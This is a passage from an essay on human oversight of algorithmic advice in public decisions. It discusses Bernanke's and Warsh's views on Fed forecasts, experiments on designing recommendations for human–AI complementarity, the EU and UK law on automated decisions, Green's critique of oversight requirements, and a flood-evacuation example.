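Escape clauses are hard to word, because a precise clause omits cases nobody foresaw and a vague one gives back the discretion it was supposed to limit. Bernanke (2025), in *Improving Fed communications*, criticises a vague clause from his own time as chairman of the Federal Reserve. In September 2012 the Fed announced that it would keep buying bonds and other assets unless the labour market improved "substantially", and that it would take account of the purchases' "likely efficacy and costs", without giving details. The following year, bond markets reacted sharply when the Fed discussed buying less. Bernanke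 thinks that describing in advance what the committee would do in different conditions might have softened the reaction, but he admits that disagreement among the members made this difficult. Such disagreement often leads to vague escape clauses, because people who can't agree on what should trigger a clause can still agree on loose wording.

### Rights that depend on a record

An agency could give wider authority to officials whose past overrides turned out well. This would preserve the skill of the better bail judges and take authority away from the others. But most officials' individual records are too short to judge by, and officials who know that the agency is tracking their results will avoid difficult cases.

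An agency can build a record without exposing the public to bad overrides by having new officials log the overrides they would have made while it follows the model. In a bail court, this would also reveal some of the missing outcomes, because the court would release people the judge wanted to detain and could see whether they came back. The drawback is that the agency ignores good overrides during the test period, which may be acceptable when the risk is a missed court date but hardly when it is a flood.

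### Publishing the advice beside the decision

The official may also be free to depart from the advice as long as the public can see both the advice and her decision. She keeps all her discretion, but it is harder for her to override the advice quietly or to present a convenient model as the only one.

Bernanke's paper, published by the Brookings Institution, proposes something like this for the Fed. The Fed publishes its members' projections four times a year, including the "dot plot" of where each member expects interest rates to go. It does not publish the assumptions behind these projections, and it keeps the staff's forecast private for five years. Almost all other major central banks publish a single, detailed forecast when they announce a decision. The Fed's committee tried to agree on one in 2012 and failed, partly because its 19 participants are spread across the country and meet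 for only two days at a time.

Bernanke would therefore make the staff responsible for the forecast, which would not need the committee's approval. Once a quarter, the Fed would publish it in an *Economic Review* alongside the committee's decision, with its assumptions and sometimes alternative scenarios. Committee members already answer written questions about whether they agree with the staff's forecast, and the Fed would publish a summary of their answers immediately instead of after five years. Outsiders could then see when the committee had departed from the staff's advice, and roughly why.

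Some staff worry that publishing their forecast would make them less frank. For example, they might hesitate to show the committee the effects of a tax change that Congress had not yet passed. Bernanke proposes basing the published forecast on current policy and keeping such scenarios internal. He points to the European Central Bank, whose staff publish a forecast that its policymakers do not formally approve. Observers take it seriously because policymakers keep referring to it, and the bank has sometimes waited for the next forecast before making a decision.

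This precedent shows that the arrangement is workable, but not that it leads to better decisions. It also suggests that members may find it harder to depart from a forecast once the public treats it as the natural starting point, much as decision-makers can be blamed for departing from a recommendation. Bernanke also suggests that staff discuss the forecast with policymakers before the meeting, and expects the two sides' views to converge over time. That would make the forecast more relevant to policy, but a forecast that staff have adjusted towards the committee's opinion is a weaker check on that opinion.

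The Fed may be moving the other way. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in 2026, submitted no projections in June, so the dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19, as Saphir (2026) reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*. He appointed a task force and said he would not be surprised by a new framework by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything* describes his view that markets fixate on published forecasts, which constrain the committee. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth. In October, Warsh announced fewer voting meetings and more time for discussing strategy, according to Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains*.

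Warsh's objection applies better to the dots than to Bernanke's proposal. A member who has published an expected interest rate may feel bound by it, whereas a staff forecast commits nobody on the committee. The objection still partly applies to the proposal, because the staff have to assume some path for interest rates, and Bernanke accepts that investors could read that path as a signal.

### Recommendations that stay silent

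All these arrangements regulate the official and leave the recommendation unchanged. The designer can instead change when the algorithm gives advice and what it advises. A recommendation does good or harm only when it changes the official's decision, so the best advice may differ from what the algorithm should do if it decided alone.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. A perfectly rational person with either piece of information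 alone would decide correctly 76 per cent of the time.

| What the algorithm recommended | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.5% |
| The best decision for each personality type | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| The best decision for each type, leaving out engineers | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

People using the most accurate algorithm did only as well as it could have done alone. They did better with the one that ignored engineers, because they did not need help judging engineers. For example, most type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them. The algorithm that ignored engineers therefore recommended against hiring type E applicants, which was right for the other jobs, and participants could overrule it for engineers. They departed from its recommendations in 26 per cent of cases, compared with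 20 per cent for the most accurate algorithm. An agency that judged the two algorithms by how often staff followed them would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

Allowing the algorithm to withhold a recommendation helped when it was otherwise designed to decide alone. Combining this with advice that already allowed for what people knew should in theory have worked best, but it brought no further gain, perhaps because the combined design was harder to understand.

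The game's participants worked under favourable conditions. They could see a chart of all the applicants, knew exactly what the algorithm left out, and had no friends among the candidates. An official who followed the best design blindly would turn away good engineers. Such advice would therefore be dangerous for the average bail judge, who does not seem to know which cases she understands better than the algorithm.

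Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, go further and fit the algorithm to one person. Their program estimates how likely she is to accept advice that contradicts her, and normally withholds the advice if she would probably reject it. It also takes into account the time she would spend thinking the disagreement over. It improved results in simulations, which used simulated people rather than real ones. The idea is awkward for a public body, because an official who stubbornly rejects good advice would stop receiving it and her log would show hardly any overrides.

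### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

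Under official guidance, having a person sign the algorithm's decisions is not enough to get round this, because human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice made evasion harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, not just a formula.

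Under these rulings, a welfare office that requires its staff to follow a score is making automated decisions, even if a member of staff signs each letter. It therefore needs a law that permits such decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output, but it does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

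The United Kingdom loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced a general restriction copied from Article 22 with permission for most automated decisions, but kept tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn of the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the Act does not specify how well the human has to do the job.

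### Green's objection

Green mainly objects that nobody checked whether people can do what such laws require. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

He argues that people judge algorithmic output badly. In the experiments he reviews, they often reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice, and explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is inherently hard.

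A duty of oversight can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because they could use their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be reliable if it does. Oversight also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial match, the system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, not the choice of system.

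Green wants to keep humans involved, but he would require an agency to justify an algorithmic tool in writing before using it. He would forbid some uses, however accurate the tool. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the tool is reliable, and that people make better decisions with it. It would test this in the laboratory, usually on members of the public and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology.

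The best reply to Green is that he requires evidence for the tool but not for the people who would decide without it. If the evidence for a tool is insufficient, his default is to leave the decision to people, however well or badly they decide. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than random release would have done, and Dakar's officials undertaxed the most expensive houses. Green says that agencies can constrain officials in other ways, but these also need testing.

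Later evidence supports his view of how people perform. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. But where the law requires a human to decide, the algorithm cannot be used alone, so the relevant comparison is with an official who has no algorithm. In the hiring game, people given even the ordinary algorithm did almost seven points better than people without one. The game also shows that poor oversight results partly from poor design, which agencies can change.

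The Wisconsin bail trial is close to the kind of test Green wants, though it took place in a working court. The tool would fail his test on the interim results, because the scores did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. An agency that had assumed a judge must decide better with a score than without one would have been wrong, which is a strong argument for testing first. Better oversight would not answer Green's other point, that some tools are unjust even when they work. The SCHUFA ruling is partly in line with his position, because it focuses on the organisation that produces the score rather than the person who signs the decision.

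A flood agency would struggle to meet his standard with real floods because they are too rare. But it could give its officials records from past nights of high water, with and without the model's forecast, and see which decisions were better.

### Two devices in the river town

The model used by the official in the river town gives a 5 per cent chance of a flood. She has seen water seeping through the levee and estimates the chance at 13 per cent, so evacuating would reduce the expected loss by about 3.

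When there are only two possible actions, a band that limits how far an official may move the forecast tends to allow either too little or almost everything. Suppose the agency lets her move it by up to 5 points, and the town evacuates if the result is above 10 per cent. She can raise the model's forecast of 5 per cent only to 10, so people stay at home. A band of 8 points would let her order the evacuation, but it would let any official do the same whenever the model's forecast was above 2 per cent, whether or not there was water on the levee.

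An escape clause fits her doubt better. The agency could permit an evacuation whenever an official sees seepage and a second person confirms it. This would let her act while preventing a colleague who wants to look vigilant from ordering an evacuation when the levee is dry. The confirmation has to be quick, perhaps a photograph sent to an engineer, because a delay could easily lose more than the 3 units at stake. If the agency is more worried about officials who keep quiet in election week, it can make evacuation compulsory once the seepage is confirmed.

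The clause gives her no authority if she has seen nothing and only thinks that the second model deserves a weight of 30 per cent, which would put the chance of a flood at 11 per cent. She should take that general doubt to the people who choose the agency's models. A seepage clause also does not cover the drifting barge, so the agency needs a broader clause. Under it, two officials together may order an evacuation because of an event that the model leaves out, and must report the next day on what they saw.
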